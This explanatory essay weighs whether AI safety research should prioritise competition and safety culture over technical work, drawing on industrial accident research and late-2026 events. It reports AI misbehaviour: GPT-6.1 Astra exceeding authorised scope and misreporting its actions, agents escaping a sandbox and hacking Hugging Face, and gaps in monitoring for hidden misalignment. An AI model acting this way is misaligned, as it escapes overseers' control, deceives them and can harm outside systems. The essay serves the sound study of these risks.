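# Should AI safety research give priority to the competition and culture in which AI is developed?

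## What the indirect factors are, and how competitive AI development has become

AI safety is the field of research and practice that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes an academic discipline that ranges from speculative theory about aligning advanced systems with human interests to engineering problems such as adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs altered to make it fail. Those topics concern the AI system itself, while other work concerns the conditions under which companies and states build such systems, including how hard they compete, what they lose by being cautious, and what their engineers regard as normal practice. People in the field disagree about whether work on those conditions deserves priority.

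Much of the disagreement is about the period leading up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some definitions set the bar higher. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Technical safety research is work on AI systems themselves to make them behave as their makers intend or to detect when they do not.

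Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, sort safety work with an equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs in the equation mean only that the terms interact. A driver lowers the hazard by slowing down, the exposure by taking safer roads and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. In AI, alignment research lowers the hazard by making systems less prone to dishonesty or power-seeking. Monitoring lowers exposure by finding hazards such as hidden functions in a model, and robustness lowers vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika add a fourth area, systemic safety, which can lower all the terms at once. It deals with the setting in which people build and use AI.

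An indirect factor is a condition that affects how safely people build AI without being part of any AI system (some authors write "diffuse" or "systemic" factor). Hendrycks and Mazeika list, among others, the attitudes of a system's creators, the staff and computing power that a safety team gets, the rewards a field offers, pressure from competitors, and the cost of adding a safety feature. They take these factors seriously because of research on industrial accidents. Older methods traced a chain of events back to a root cause. Complex systems contain feedback loops and many partial causes, so a researcher who must show that each project directly prevents a failure will overlook much of what causes failures. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) goes further and argues that design choices on the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. Both works apply lessons from industries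 with long accident records. It is an open question how well those lessons transfer to a technology whose makers only partly understand its inner workings.

### Three kinds of indirect factor

The first kind of indirect factor is norms and safety culture. A norm is a practice that people in a field expect of one another, whether or not a rule requires it. Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits of an organisation or field towards safety, including whether people can raise concerns without penalty. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a warning, because NASA had slipped into a "launch culture" that put keeping up the pace of launches ahead of safety. Inspecting the shuttle's parts would not have revealed this culture.

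Incentives are gains or losses, in money, status or legal exposure, that make a choice more or less attractive. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) describes a case from its interviews in which employees received bonuses for submitting documents describing hazards that later came to light. Incentives can also go wrong. One consultant interviewed complained that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer recruits, which produces paperwork without changing the product.

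Market structure means how many developers there are and how closely matched they are. The clearest current example is the open-weight model, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines as one whose trained weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run. In August 2026 the analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, described a growing worry in the industry that if open models stay close to the best closed ones at a fraction of the price, models may become a commodity, with disastrous effects on the frontier developers' margins. A company with lower margins has less to spend on anything that does not bring in customers.

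These kinds of factors affect one another. Close rivals change how much a developer gives up by being cautious, and people who work for years with such trade-offs come to think of them as normal. Technical research also affects these factors. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that better anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour in a system, makes safety features and inspection cheaper. It therefore lowers the safety cost, which is what a developer gives up in speed, money or capability to make a system safer.

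### One release decision

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 to power ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it reported truthfully on what it had done. On September 28 the company said it would hold the model back. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour.

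Technical safety research produced the two test results, but someone at OpenAI had to treat a bad result as a reason to stop. Norms and safety culture affect whether that happens. Beaumont attributes the concerns to the company's own researchers. OpenAI has written down some of its norms in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced that the Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards before release, although the company wrote these rules itself and can change them.

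OpenAI had a commercial incentive to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but its reputation and its relations with Washington were reasons to hold it back. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected the model to be a major improvement, above all at working without human help. Holding it back therefore meant forgoing something customers would pay for. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that shifting focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The government had already shown that it would step in. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *The US government asks OpenAI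 to slow its next model’s release*, that officials wanted access to GPT-5.6 approved customer by customer.

Market structure determined how much ground a developer would lose by waiting. A month of extra testing uses up a twelfth of a one-year lead over the nearest rival, but a third of a three-month lead. OpenAI was fairly well placed to wait, because its customers already had something new. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models, Sol and Luna, the week before. By December 3 the commentator Zvi (2026), in *AI #197*, was calling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model. The case is evidence that a frontier developer will hold back a product on safety grounds in the middle of a race, but it is weaker evidence about what the same company would do with nothing else to sell and a rival about to launch.

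### The competition in late 2026

*Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists four American companies as the leaders in AI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on December 3, with 368 on an index built to compare models over time.

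Raschka measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones by looking up when a public closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly gives an average gap of about four months. In a ranking of September 1, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

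Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no obvious trend in the gap between the leaders and their followers. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The leaders have had followers a few months behind them for more than two years, and have stayed ahead by continuing to improve their models. Companies may also have stronger models that they keep private, in which case the real gap is wider than the public one.

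*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, and observes that frontier developers must outpace competitors to earn a profit on that investment. Martin estimates AI capital spending at up to 2.5 percent of US gross domestic product in 2027. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and Mills describes pressure on them to keep offering better models to justify such prices. Anthropic listed on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Altman had said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering.

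Governments also have a stake in AI competition. In September, Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, says that countries have a growing interest in developing the most capable systems. It also argues that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Any proposal to reduce competition has to address the risk of concentrating power in particular.

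Yet in September the heads of these companies called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of "pacing", deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, and leaders at the other three companies agreed within a day. AI stocks fell that week. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Strictly, that description fits a slightly different game. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing even if the other is certain to slow down, so assurance is useless without a penalty for racing anyway. If each company would slow down once it could trust the other, a reliable way to check that both had done so might be enough. Which game the companies are playing depends on how much one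 would gain by racing alone, which is hard to judge from public statements.

### What a hypercompetitive culture would look like

A race is a contest in which developers gain by being first and can move faster by spending less on safety. A hypercompetitive culture is a further stage, in which the industry puts being first above other aims and cutting safety work to get there is normal. A race can exist without such a culture. Four signs in developers' conduct help distinguish the two.

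Shortened testing is the most direct evidence of competitive pressure. If the time between the end of training and release falls while models grow more capable, companies are basing the schedule on something other than safety. Skipped safeguards also suggest this. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models that companies run internally. A count of models and missing safeguards would be stronger evidence than this testimony, but the testimony concerns the stage of development that outsiders see least.

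It is harder to tell whether AI companies have become more secretive. Mills reports that models now reveal less about how they arrive at their answers, even as chief executives offer more outside oversight. In August, however, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which described two worrying developments. One was an incident in which its AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The other was early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities. A company determined to hide its problems would not have volunteered the evidence about Astra, though announcing a dangerous capability also advertises a powerful product.

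Releases timed against rivals would be a third sign. Gangwar described OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed" in September, but speed alone proves little. Stronger evidence would be that managers brought a launch forward because a competitor was about to announce something, which usually becomes public only through insiders or leaked documents.

Insiders speak up only if doing so is safe, so the other signs depend on whether dissent is penalized. Some dissent clearly does occur. Mills writes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, has since been invited to talk to current employees about AI safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report of November 24, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people working at the two companies no longer believe their strongest in-house models are safe to release. Open argument is a mark of a working safety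 culture, but what happens afterwards to the careers of the people who argue is a better test.

Even clear evidence of poor safety practices leaves their cause uncertain. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish race dynamics, which push companies to deploy before adequate testing, from corporate indifference, in which a company accepts known risks for profit. An indifferent company would test too little even if it had no competitors. The paper reproduces grades from the summer of 2025 in which no leading developer scored above a D for its planning against existential risks, those from which humanity could never recover. These grades could reflect competitive pressure, indifference, or the fact that nobody yet knew what a good plan would contain.

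The evidence from 2026 fits an intense race with periods of restraint better than a settled hypercompetitive culture. The strongest evidence of restraint is that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause came after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so it is much less reassuring than a pause made before any accident.

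### Three questions that the debate runs together

Indirect factors matter if the same companies, with the same technical knowledge, would build safer systems under less pressure or with better habits. Accident research in other industries suggests that they would. The GPT-6.1 Astra case also suggests this, since the test results had an effect because people at the company acted on them.

Whether research can change those factors is a separate question from how much they matter. Weather greatly affects aircraft safety, for example, but engineers design around it because they cannot change it. Someone could accept all of Hendrycks and Mazeika's claims about competitive pressure and still doubt that a few hundred researchers can do much about an industry with $7 trillion to spend. That doubt is weaker for the habits of a single laboratory than for the structure of the whole market, so the answer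 may well differ between factors.

Even if the answer to both of the other questions is yes, competition and culture may not deserve priority. That also depends on how neglected and tractable they are, meaning how little work they receive and how much progress extra work would bring, compared with what the same people could achieve in technical safety research. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a research programme that emphasises incentives and safety culture, describes itself as a complement to existing approaches, not a replacement. It therefore claims that these factors are important without claiming that they should come first. The two kinds of work also overlap, which complicates the comparison. A cheap, reliable monitoring tool, for example, comes from technical research, but also makes caution less expensive for every competing developer.

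## The case for giving priority to indirect factors

Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside, then an undergraduate at Yale, made the most developed argument for working on indirect factors in the 2022 essays that set out Pragmatic AI Safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika used much of the same reasoning in their paper that year. The argument begins with accidents in other industries, identifies conditions that made them more likely, and ends with advice on how a research field should divide its effort. Any claim about priority depends mostly on that last step.

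### Accidents with several causes

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 after it left port with its bow doors open. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson lists what went wrong on board: a deckhand overslept and did not close the doors, the bosun did not check them, and the captain was in a hurry to leave. An investigator could call any of these the root cause, and Leveson considers the choice arbitrary. Investigators usually pick an operator's mistake or a broken part, because these are events with a time and a place. They leave out pressure to keep to a schedule because it is not an event.

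After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's chief executive described a chain of events that included the pilots and flight-control software, and said a software fix could break the chain. Leveson agreed that the software needed fixing but asked why the events had happened, including whether competition from Airbus's A320neo had affected Boeing managers' decisions and whether the regulator had too few resources. The accident reports had not yet appeared, and Leveson called these questions speculation. They illustrate what a chain of events leaves out, but they are not evidence that competition caused the crashes.

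Accidents can happen even when no part is broken. *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (Leveson, 2019) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was designed to cut the descent engines once sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. Engineers had chosen to start the software early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Testing each component against its specification would not have revealed the problem. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, engineers in aviation and aerospace developed system safety in the 1950s because their systems had become too complex for methods that follow one chain of causes.

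Hendrycks and Woodside therefore object to choosing AI safety projects only by how directly they reduce the risk of catastrophe. By that standard, smoking would not count as a cause of lung cancer, since many smokers never get the disease and some patients never smoked. They also give the example of national wealth. Children in richer countries are less likely to die young, although nobody can credit a particular child's survival to economic growth.

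These examples also show a weakness in the argument. Epidemiologists know that smoking causes cancer because they have compared very large numbers of people, but, as Hendrycks and Woodside admit, no one can compare large numbers of AI catastrophes. They rely instead on factors that have mattered in many dangerous industries, and assume that these will also matter for AI. They still want researchers to explain how a project could help, even indirectly, partly because indirect work can drift from its original aim.

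One reader of the essays objected that other industries learned from repeated accidents, whereas humanity might not survive its first serious AI failure. Leveson (2025) offers a partial answer in *Designing an Effective SMS* (safety management system). Warning signs almost always precede a major loss, so an organisation can learn from small incidents if it can distinguish them from noise. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in the summer of 2026 was such a warning, and the company acted on it. The answer is weaker for a system that conceals what it is doing, because it may produce no visible warning until it is too late.

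### How the factors act

Hendrycks and Mazeika compile a list of contributing factors from research on industrial safety, and Hendrycks and Woodside compile a similar one. Apart from safety culture, the main factors work as follows.

| Factor | How it affects safety |
|---|---|
| Safety team resources | Staff, computing power and data budgets limit which experiments a safety team can run |
| Incentives | People do more safety work if it earns rewards even when it adds no capability; retaliation against whistleblowers suppresses warnings |
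| Leadership | Informed and prudent leaders are more likely to recognise a danger and act on it |
| Productivity pressure | Teams in a hurry cut corners and ignore troubling signs |
| Competition pressure | Rivals with lower standards can move faster, which gives everyone a reason to lower their own |
| Rules and social pressure | Regulators and the public push companies to fix failures, often after the harm |
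| Safety cost | Designers include more safety features when each one costs less |
| Alarm fatigue | Repeated false alarms teach people to ignore real ones |

Several of these factors affect one another. In 2023 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside described a hypothetical case in which competition leads a company to save money on information security, and someone then steals one of its models and uses it to do harm. An investigator would find the thief and the security flaw, but might never ask whether competition contributed.

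Incentives would matter even if researchers solved alignment, because companies would still have to choose to use the solution. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that safety is expensive and is also a common good. A company that lowers the risk of human extinction pays the full cost, while everyone alive benefits, so it will spend less on this than would be best for everyone. Other incentives, such as fear of liability or of losing customers, could close some of the gap for ordinary accidents if they were strong enough. They would do less for extinction, because no courts or customers would be left to penalise the company.

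### Why safety culture comes first on the list

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Leveson's judgement, from a 2020 workshop presentation, that fixing safety culture would do more to prevent accidents than fixing any other contributing factor. This expert judgement carries weight because Leveson has spent 45 years comparing organisations that have many accidents with those that have few or none.

Leveson describes five cultures found in organisations with many accidents. In a culture of risk acceptance, people treat accidents as the price of productivity. In a culture of denial, staff give managers the good news they want and dismiss warnings without investigating them. In a culture of compliance, people aim only to satisfy the regulator. In a culture of paperwork, a separate group produces long safety documents that hardly affect the people who design and run the product. In a culture of "swagger",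 people see caution as weakness.

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* recounts the findings of the accident report on a British Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The report concluded that safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe, were a major contributor to the accident and had created a culture that put "paper safety" ahead of real safety. AI companies now publish long safety frameworks and test reports, and outsiders rely heavily on these documents to judge them. The Nimrod report is a reason to ask whether the people who write such documents can change the product.

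Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, tells two stories that show how the value of a good technique depends on an organisation's culture. In the first, two people spent five months using STPA to analyse an American missile defence system just before deployment. They found so many ways for it to launch a missile by accident that the agency delayed deployment by six months. In the second, analysts used STPA on naval escort vessels that had collided twice during tests, and found dangerous scenarios that the standard methods had missed. An admiral rejected the findings, saying that the navy had used its existing method for 40 years and that it worked fine. Within two months of entering service, a vessel ran into a submarine in a scenario that the analysts had described. These are anecdotes from the method's inventor, and the two organisations surely differed in ways other than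 culture.

Other support for the ranking is weaker than it looks. The MIT Energy Initiative reports that management commitment to safety is the most important factor separating organisations with high and low accident rates, but it cites a 1995 work by Leveson, so the claim comes from the same expert. Researchers at the University of Bristol (2018) studied major industrial accidents and grouped the recurring causes under ten themes, including leadership, operational culture and the business environment. Their study confirms that these factors recur but does not rank them. A study of accidents alone also cannot show how many organisations had the same faults but no accident.

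Alcoa, an aluminium company, achieved what the National Academies call a remarkable record of both safety and profitability under Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000. The example counts against the belief that safety must make a company less competitive. However, Alcoa's workers faced familiar dangers such as heavy machinery and molten metal, and engineers knew how to protect people from them.

The same difference affects how well Leveson's ranking applies to AI. In aviation or on submarines, engineers mostly know what makes the machine safe, so a disaster often means that somebody failed to use that knowledge. Culture naturally ranks first in such industries. When nobody yet knows how to make a system safe, a conscientious organisation can refuse to build it or build it slowly, but it cannot make the system safe through conscientiousness alone.

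Leveson also argues that top managers set a safety culture through what they reward and whom they appoint. In her view, new slogans and rules have little lasting effect if people's underlying values stay the same, and trying to change the culture without changing its environment is "doomed to failure". For an AI company, that environment includes its rivals and investors. The reader who warned that humanity might not survive its first serious failure with AI also asked who would enforce a safety culture when any company that adopted one would fall behind. So even if culture is the most important factor, reducing competition may be the best way to improve it.

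Hendrycks and Woodside started instead from the state of the field in 2022, when many machine learning researchers dismissed talk of alignment and arguments about extinction could easily backfire. They proposed giving these researchers interesting, well-defined safety problems, with benchmarks, funding and prizes, and expected safety norms to develop once safety had become ordinary work. They also wanted to win over top researchers, because they expected experiments on the most advanced systems to become so expensive that only a handful of people would direct them. Money alone would not attract these researchers, because most of them care more about the problem than the pay. Much of this plan for changing the culture consists of technical research, chosen partly for its effect on the people who do it. Work on reliability, for example, trains engineers to think about rare failures.

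### An invented example of factors that multiply

The case for spreading effort depends on Hendrycks and Woodside's argument that the factors multiply, so a very low value for one greatly lowers the whole product. A safe design achieves little if it is too expensive to use, or if someone else builds an unsafe version first.

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, and none is an estimate. Suppose that a good outcome requires a safety technique to exist, the leading developer to adopt it, and no rival to undercut that developer with an unsafe system:

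Chance of a good outcome = (a technique exists) × (it is adopted) × (no rival undercuts it) = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12

A funder can raise any one of the three factors by 0.1. The middle column below shows the results from this starting point, and the right-hand column shows the results if the chance that a technique exists starts at only 0.1.

| What the funder raises by 0.1 | Technique starts at 0.8 | Technique starts at 0.1 |
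|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.120 | 0.015 |
| A technique exists | 0.135 | 0.030 |
| It is adopted | 0.160 | 0.020 |
| No rival undercuts it | 0.144 | 0.018 |

Raising a factor by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the product of the other two, so raising the lowest factor always does the most good. That means work on adoption when a technique probably exists, and technical research when one probably doesn't. Which of these a person would prioritize therefore depends heavily on how close they think researchers are to a working technique. Two people could disagree about that even if they both accept everything Hendrycks and Woodside say about accidents.

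Because the factors are multiplied, the others also limit how much improving any one of them can achieve. In the middle column, even a guaranteed technique would give a chance of only 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is less than one step of work on adoption achieves. In the right-hand column, perfect adoption and perfectly restrained rivals would still leave the chance at 0.1.

This ranking assumes that each step costs the same and raises a factor by a fixed 0.1. In the middle column, a step on adoption gains 0.04 and a step on the technique gains 0.015, so adoption is the better investment only if its step costs less than about 2.7 times as much. Changing the habits of a trillion-dollar company may well cost more than that. If a given amount of money instead raised whichever factor it was spent on by a tenth of its current value, all three options would tie at 0.132.

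The example also assumes that raising one factor leaves the others unchanged. But a technical advance might make the technique cheaper as well as more likely to exist. If it raised the first factor to 0.9 and adoption from 0.3 to 0.35, the result would be 0.1575, almost as good as the step on adoption. Work on adoption could also do less good than the example suggests if it improves one company's conduct but leaves the competition around it unchanged. The leading developer might adopt the technique, slow down as a result, and give its rivals a chance to undercut it. If adoption rose to 0.4 while the chance of no undercutting fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the result would be 0.128, and the money would have done more good in technical research.

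Finally, the example allows only one route to a good outcome. The simple product would not apply if AI systems turned out to be safe without any special technique, or if governments stopped development until one existed.

Hendrycks and Woodside overstate their case when they say that working on a single factor amounts to setting the rest to zero. A factor that no safety researcher works on still has whatever value it would have without them. Companies have their own reasons to avoid embarrassing failures, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so adoption does not depend entirely on outsiders who work on norms.

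### Spreading effort across a portfolio

Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that the field should diversify because it is uncertain which factor matters most. An individual researcher can sensibly specialise in whatever looks best, but if everyone does so and their judgements are similar, the whole field depends on a single bet. They compare diversifying research to finance, where investors avoid putting all their money into one favourite.

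A commenter on the essay argued that the analogy is mistaken. Investors diversify to make their results vary less, and will give up some expected return to do so. Safety work aims to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so it has no reason to make that trade.

A second invented example shows why the commenter is right. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. One project is sure to lower it to 28 percent. Another has a one in ten chance of lowering it to 10 percent, and otherwise does nothing. With the second project, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 percent. That project will probably achieve nothing, which would trouble an investor, but it gives humanity the same chance of survival as the first. If the first project lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 29 percent, choosing it for its reliability would leave that chance one percentage point higher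 than choosing the second.

Aversion to risk therefore gives the field no reason to spread its effort, but diminishing returns may. If the first researchers on a problem take the most promising questions, later researchers achieve less, and at some point a new researcher does more good elsewhere. The commenter accepted this in principle but doubted that AI safety had reached that point. A person working alone in a subfield gets little done, so the first few recruits may make one another more productive. If alignment research reduces risk only once it is complete, it also makes sense to concentrate on the approach most likely to work. And someone who is far better at interpretability (the study of how models work inside) than at anything else should probably keep working on it, even if the field is crowded.

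The value of information is a better reason. Researchers can learn from a small project whether a direction deserves a large one. The commenter agreed that this probably favours some diversity. Hendrycks and Woodside's own example supports the point, though they may not have expected it to. They complained that early safety researchers had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, while other kinds of deep learning advanced faster. Developers have since made reinforcement learning central to training their strongest models. The field has therefore changed its judgement of what matters at least twice, which is a good reason to keep several lines of work going. Information is worth less when there is little time left to use it, so people who expect AGI very soon should put less weight on this argument.

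Because the factors multiply, there is one more reason to spread effort, though a weak one. In the first invented example, which starts from 0.12, a funder with four steps reaches 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28 by putting all four into adoption, and 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288 by putting three into adoption and one into restraining rivals. The second split does slightly better because adoption is no longer the lowest factor after three steps. Diminishing returns within each factor would widen the margin.

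### What the authors ask for

Hendrycks and Woodside recommend a mixture of broad and targeted work. Broad work improves the culture, incentives or research capacity of many possible developers, while targeted work aims to align particular systems. Broad work also makes companies more likely to adopt targeted methods. Hendrycks and Woodside want some of these methods ready in advance, because new capabilities can appear without warning. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point about crises, quoting the economist Milton Friedman's view that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". A company or government that becomes cautious out of fear can only use methods that already exist.

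Hendrycks and Woodside leaned towards broad work in 2022, which is the closest they come to claiming priority for it. The machine learning community was small enough for outsiders to influence, and they thought better conditions for research would make all later work more effective. But they also said the right balance depends on the stage of development. Before deep learning, for instance, nobody could usefully have done experiments on aligning deep learning systems. By late 2026, targeted work has highly capable systems to study, while broad work must influence an industry with far more money and more settled habits. By their reasoning, both changes make the case for targeted work stronger than it was in 2022.

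Hendrycks and Mazeika's test for choosing between problems does not clearly favour indirect factors either. They recommend ranking problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, judged by what one more researcher would add. Competition and culture do well on importance, since they affect so many kinds of failure. But Hendrycks and Mazeika count a problem as more tractable when it has measurable benchmarks and researchers are making progress on them. Technical problems such as anomaly detection meet this standard, while nobody has a comparable benchmark for an AI company's safety culture, so work on culture scores lower on tractability. The test may undervalue such work, since changes in norms are hard to measure even when they are large.

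Complex-systems theory also gives reformers of the industry reason for caution. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, teaches that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. *Complex Systems are Hard to Control*, an essay that credits Hendrycks with early work on this perspective, applies the warning to deep learning systems and says that firms, markets and cultures also respond badly to straightforward attempts at control. A new reporting rule, for example, might lead companies to hire people to write reports without making their systems safer. The safety cases for the Nimrod were meant to make the aircraft safer, but they became a paperwork exercise.

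## The case for keeping technical research first

The main reason to keep technical safety research first is that if nobody knows how to make a model safe, good norms can only lead a company to wait. In the invented example of multiplied factors, this is the case where a technique probably doesn't exist.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture. Mowshowitz thinks the company could succeed if AI safety mainly requires competent operations and people who care about the future, but that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that.

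### Where the safety of current models comes from

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

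Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxing would probably prevent a catastrophe in many cases where a model was misaligned. If METR is right, most of the reassurance comes from limits on what the models can do, and those limits loosen with each new generation. Anthropic acknowledges, as one weakness of its argument, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

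The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR has come to similar conclusions about a different danger, that models might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way, but it relied on other evidence indicating that the model was not capable enough. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already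 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

A developer with a relatively strong safety culture could not make a convincing case that its models were aligned, which is good evidence that safety techniques are lagging. That doesn't make more technical research the only sensible response, since a developer that cannot check its models also has a reason to build them more slowly. And weak monitoring may reflect a company's lack of effort as well as gaps in what anyone knows.

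### Feedback and skills

With a good benchmark, a technical researcher can test a change the day they make it. Someone who advises a company on its safety culture may wait years for an incident that tests the advice, and even then cannot tell what would have happened without the advice.

Surveying employees is quicker but unreliable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR concluded that the answers gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. A survey about attitudes to safety would probably be harder to get right, because employees may know which answers their managers want.

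However, not all technical work gets good feedback. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that many questions in AI safety have no verifiable answer. Research on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks from future systems, and testing for deception requires judging what a model believes and intends. Researchers therefore get good feedback on problems such as anomaly detection but poor feedback on whether a capable model is hiding its aims, and the case for putting technical research first depends heavily on the second problem.

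Most people with a doctorate in machine learning will probably do more good in technical research, because their training did not teach them how to reform a large company or draft a law. That is a good reason for them to choose technical work, but it matters less to a funder, who can hire people who have run safety departments or worked for regulators.

### How a cheaper method changes incentives

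Technical research can also change what companies want to do. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect future developers to weigh a safety feature's drawbacks against its benefits, so a safety method with smaller drawbacks could spread among competitors without anyone persuading them that safety matters. Research can deter attackers in the same way, because removing a vulnerability makes an attack more expensive.

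Suppose that a developer adopts a safety method only if the delay costs less than the loss the company expects to avoid:

Weeks of delay × cost per week < reduction in the chance of an incident × company's loss from an incident

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company believes its next model has a 4 percent chance of causing a serious incident, which would cost it $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. A safety method would halve that chance, preventing an expected loss of 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million. But it would also delay the launch by six weeks, at $50 million a week. The company declines to use the method because it would cost $300 million to save an expected $100 million.

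| Situation | Cost of delay | Expected loss prevented | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 × $50m = $300m | $100m | No |
| Researchers cut the delay to one week | 1 × $50m = $50m | $100m | Yes |
| A liability law raises the company's loss to $20bn | 6 × $50m = $300m | $400m | Yes |
| Weaker competition cuts the weekly cost to $15m | 6 × $15m = $90m | $100m | Yes |
| One-week delay, but a close rival raises the weekly cost to $150m | 1 × $150m = $150m | $100m | No |

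Researchers, legislators and changes in the market can each lead developers to adopt the method. The practical advantage of the researchers' route is that publishing a method shortens the delay for every developer at once, including those in countries that would never pass the liability law. But as the last row shows, if competition becomes fierce enough, even the shorter delay is too long, and the researchers have to cut it again, to less than five days.

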